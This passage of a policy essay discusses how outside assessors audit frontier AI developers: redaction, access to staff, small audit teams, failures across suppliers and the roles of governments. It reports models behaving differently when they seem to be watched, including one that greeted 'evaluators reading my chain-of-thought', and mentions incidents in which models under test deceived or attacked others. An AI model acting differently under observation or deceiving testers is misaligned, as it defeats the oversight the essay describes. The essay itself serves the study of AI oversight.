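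Some redaction is unavoidable. A report that explained exactly how to get past a monitor would help attackers, and a company that feared losing trade secrets would show its assessors less. The usual compromise, as in the Hugging Face investigation, is to let assessors disclose whether the redactions mattered. Apollo calls this "meta-transparency" and considers it an essential part of its agreement.

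Under this compromise, readers of METR's November report know they are missing most of the best evidence. METR tells them that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to put it together. This ambiguity makes it matter more that only METR had seen the evidence, because another competent reader might reach a different conclusion and nobody outside can find out. A second independent team with the same access could at least report whether it agreed, without disclosing any secrets. Transluce's full report will go to OpenAI's committee, which is useful for OpenAI's decisions but doesn't give the public a second opinion.

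### Documents without people

Chiodo also complains that companies may offer the wrong kind of access. He says an auditor with a million documents is no better off than one with none, because "These auditors need access to people, primarily." He exaggerates, since the Hugging Face investigators got most of their findings from transcripts, but they knew what they were looking for. In an ordinary assessment, the hard part is often learning which documents matter, and an engineer might explain that in one sentence. Von Arx makes the same point when she says that employees help outside researchers find their blind spots.

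Some of OpenAI's staff, for example, had noticed the agents' message board, an early warning of the Hugging Face attack, but the leaders responsible for incident response had not grasped its significance. An assessor who reviewed only documents selected by management would probably have missed the warning too. One who could chat with the infrastructure team, or read its Slack channel, would have had a reasonable chance of noticing it. The list of approved employees is therefore one of the most serious restrictions in OpenAI's programme, because the people who know about an unrecognised problem are unlikely to be on it.

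Access to people doesn't solve every problem, because a model may also behave differently depending on who seems to be using it. Krywko describes an August study in which Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but models answered more cautiously when the user seemed to work at an AI company, and reasoned at greater length and more critically. Older models sometimes mentioned in their reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones no longer do. A model may mistake an assessor who tests it from inside the company's systems for an employee. Apollo Research found a related problem in Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which wrote "hello evaluators reading my chain-of-thought" when asked whether it was in a test. The model misbehaved significantly less than its predecessors, but Apollo was less confident in that result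 because the model remarked more often on being tested.

Chiodo's remedy is to sample the model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of real use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Embedded assessors can both read records of internal use and run their own tests under varied identities, which is one of the stronger arguments for giving them access.

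### Too few auditors

Chiodo argues that an audit team needs expertise that matches the development team's role for role, because it can't audit a role it doesn't understand. By that standard, every current team is far too small. Apollo has six people at OpenAI, and METR has six at Anthropic and is also working at OpenAI. Gyges lists understaffing among the reasons METR can't be a real check on Anthropic.

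Anthropic and Accenture's combined planned investment averages $400 million or more a year, which would pay for many auditors but won't quickly produce experienced ones. Narrow assignments make better use of the experienced auditors who already exist. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer. A team of six can do that for four claims, but not for everything a large company does. Because the developer writes the claims, assessors also need time to look for risks that no claim covers.

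AI models can do much of the reading, as they did in the Hugging Face investigation, but investigations still need people who can tell when an AI analyst has excused a deception. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would also save scarce experts from starting again with each company.

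### Failures between suppliers

Even a perfect audit of a model can miss failures that arise when several organisations combine their work. A test of an AI agent may involve the model's developer, the author of the benchmark, the organisation that runs the test, and the suppliers of the software and network. With $n$ suppliers there are

$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs, so five suppliers have ten possible places where one may rely on something that another doesn't provide.

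In AISI's cybersecurity test, the instructions didn't forbid deception and the developers' filters were off. Each choice made some sense if something else would restrain the model, but nothing did. OpenAI similarly attributed the incidents at its two outside testers to the testing set-up and its controls in combination with the models' growing abilities. Auditors looking only at the model would not have examined the testers' networks, and reviewers looking only at the networks might have assumed a less capable model.

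The Hugging Face attack crossed even more organisational boundaries, because it involved the benchmark's developers, OpenAI and the victim. The model's tendencies still mattered a great deal, but no single supplier could see the whole chain in advance.

A supply-chain audit would therefore start with what each party assumes about the others. The auditor asks the developer which controls it expects the tester to provide, then asks the tester whether it provides them. Next, the auditor tests the whole system, since two parts that are safe separately may not be safe together. Finally, someone has to establish who tells whom when a part changes, because a new model can make an unchanged network unsafe, which is roughly what happened at AISI.

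Application audits in Mökander and colleagues' scheme cover some of this, because they examine a finished product. But the company that builds the product can usually give an auditor access only to its own records. OpenAI's assessors can see a great deal within OpenAI but have no rights over its partners. These gaps also matter for legal liability. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes passages in which Amodei wants AI companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. A court could divide it fairly only if someone had kept records that covered more than one company.

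### Insiders, outsiders and governments

A company's own staff are best placed to do the work that needs speed, constant access or the power to change the model, because they know the systems and can stop a training run within the hour. This work includes reviewing training data, monitoring internal use, reading suspicious transcripts first, analysing most model internals, and making repairs. Goodfire's assignment belongs in this group, regardless of who pays its staff. But insiders have a commercial interest in finding no problems, and they share the assumptions behind their own tests, so they shouldn't be the only people who decide what counts as a failure or which records outsiders see.

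Outsiders are most useful where the company's own conclusion is reassuring and hard to check. A company usually has to explain a failure it finds, but when it finds nothing, it has every reason to move on. An outside team can check whether the company's tests would have found a problem, draw its own samples, and try attacks that the staff have not considered. Outsiders can also compare companies, using material that competitors would be unlikely to show one another. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information. METR wrote a private report for each company, then a public one after the companies had approved what it could disclose.

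Governments have powers that private assessors lack. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a public authority, while METR's access to Anthropic depends on Anthropic's consent. Gyges regards this dependence as a decisive weakness. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks more generally whether the AI industry should police itself. He notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race that Amodei wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei concedes part of the point by calling for legislation. So far, the commitments are voluntary, including those in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

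A government can set minimum terms for access, so that companies that admit assessors aren't at a disadvantage to those that refuse. It can investigate along a supply chain, where no single company can grant all the access needed, and it is well suited to run tests that depend on secret knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks. Governments can also do technical work themselves, as AISI did when Souly and colleagues tested models for sabotage. They need outside scrutiny as much as companies do. After a test of its own went wrong, AISI has planned a review with METR.

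The most important difference between an outside assessor and a regulator is what each can do when a company refuses a request. If OpenAI declines to confirm what an employee told Apollo, Apollo can publicly report that OpenAI declined, but a regulator with the right legal powers could demand the logs.
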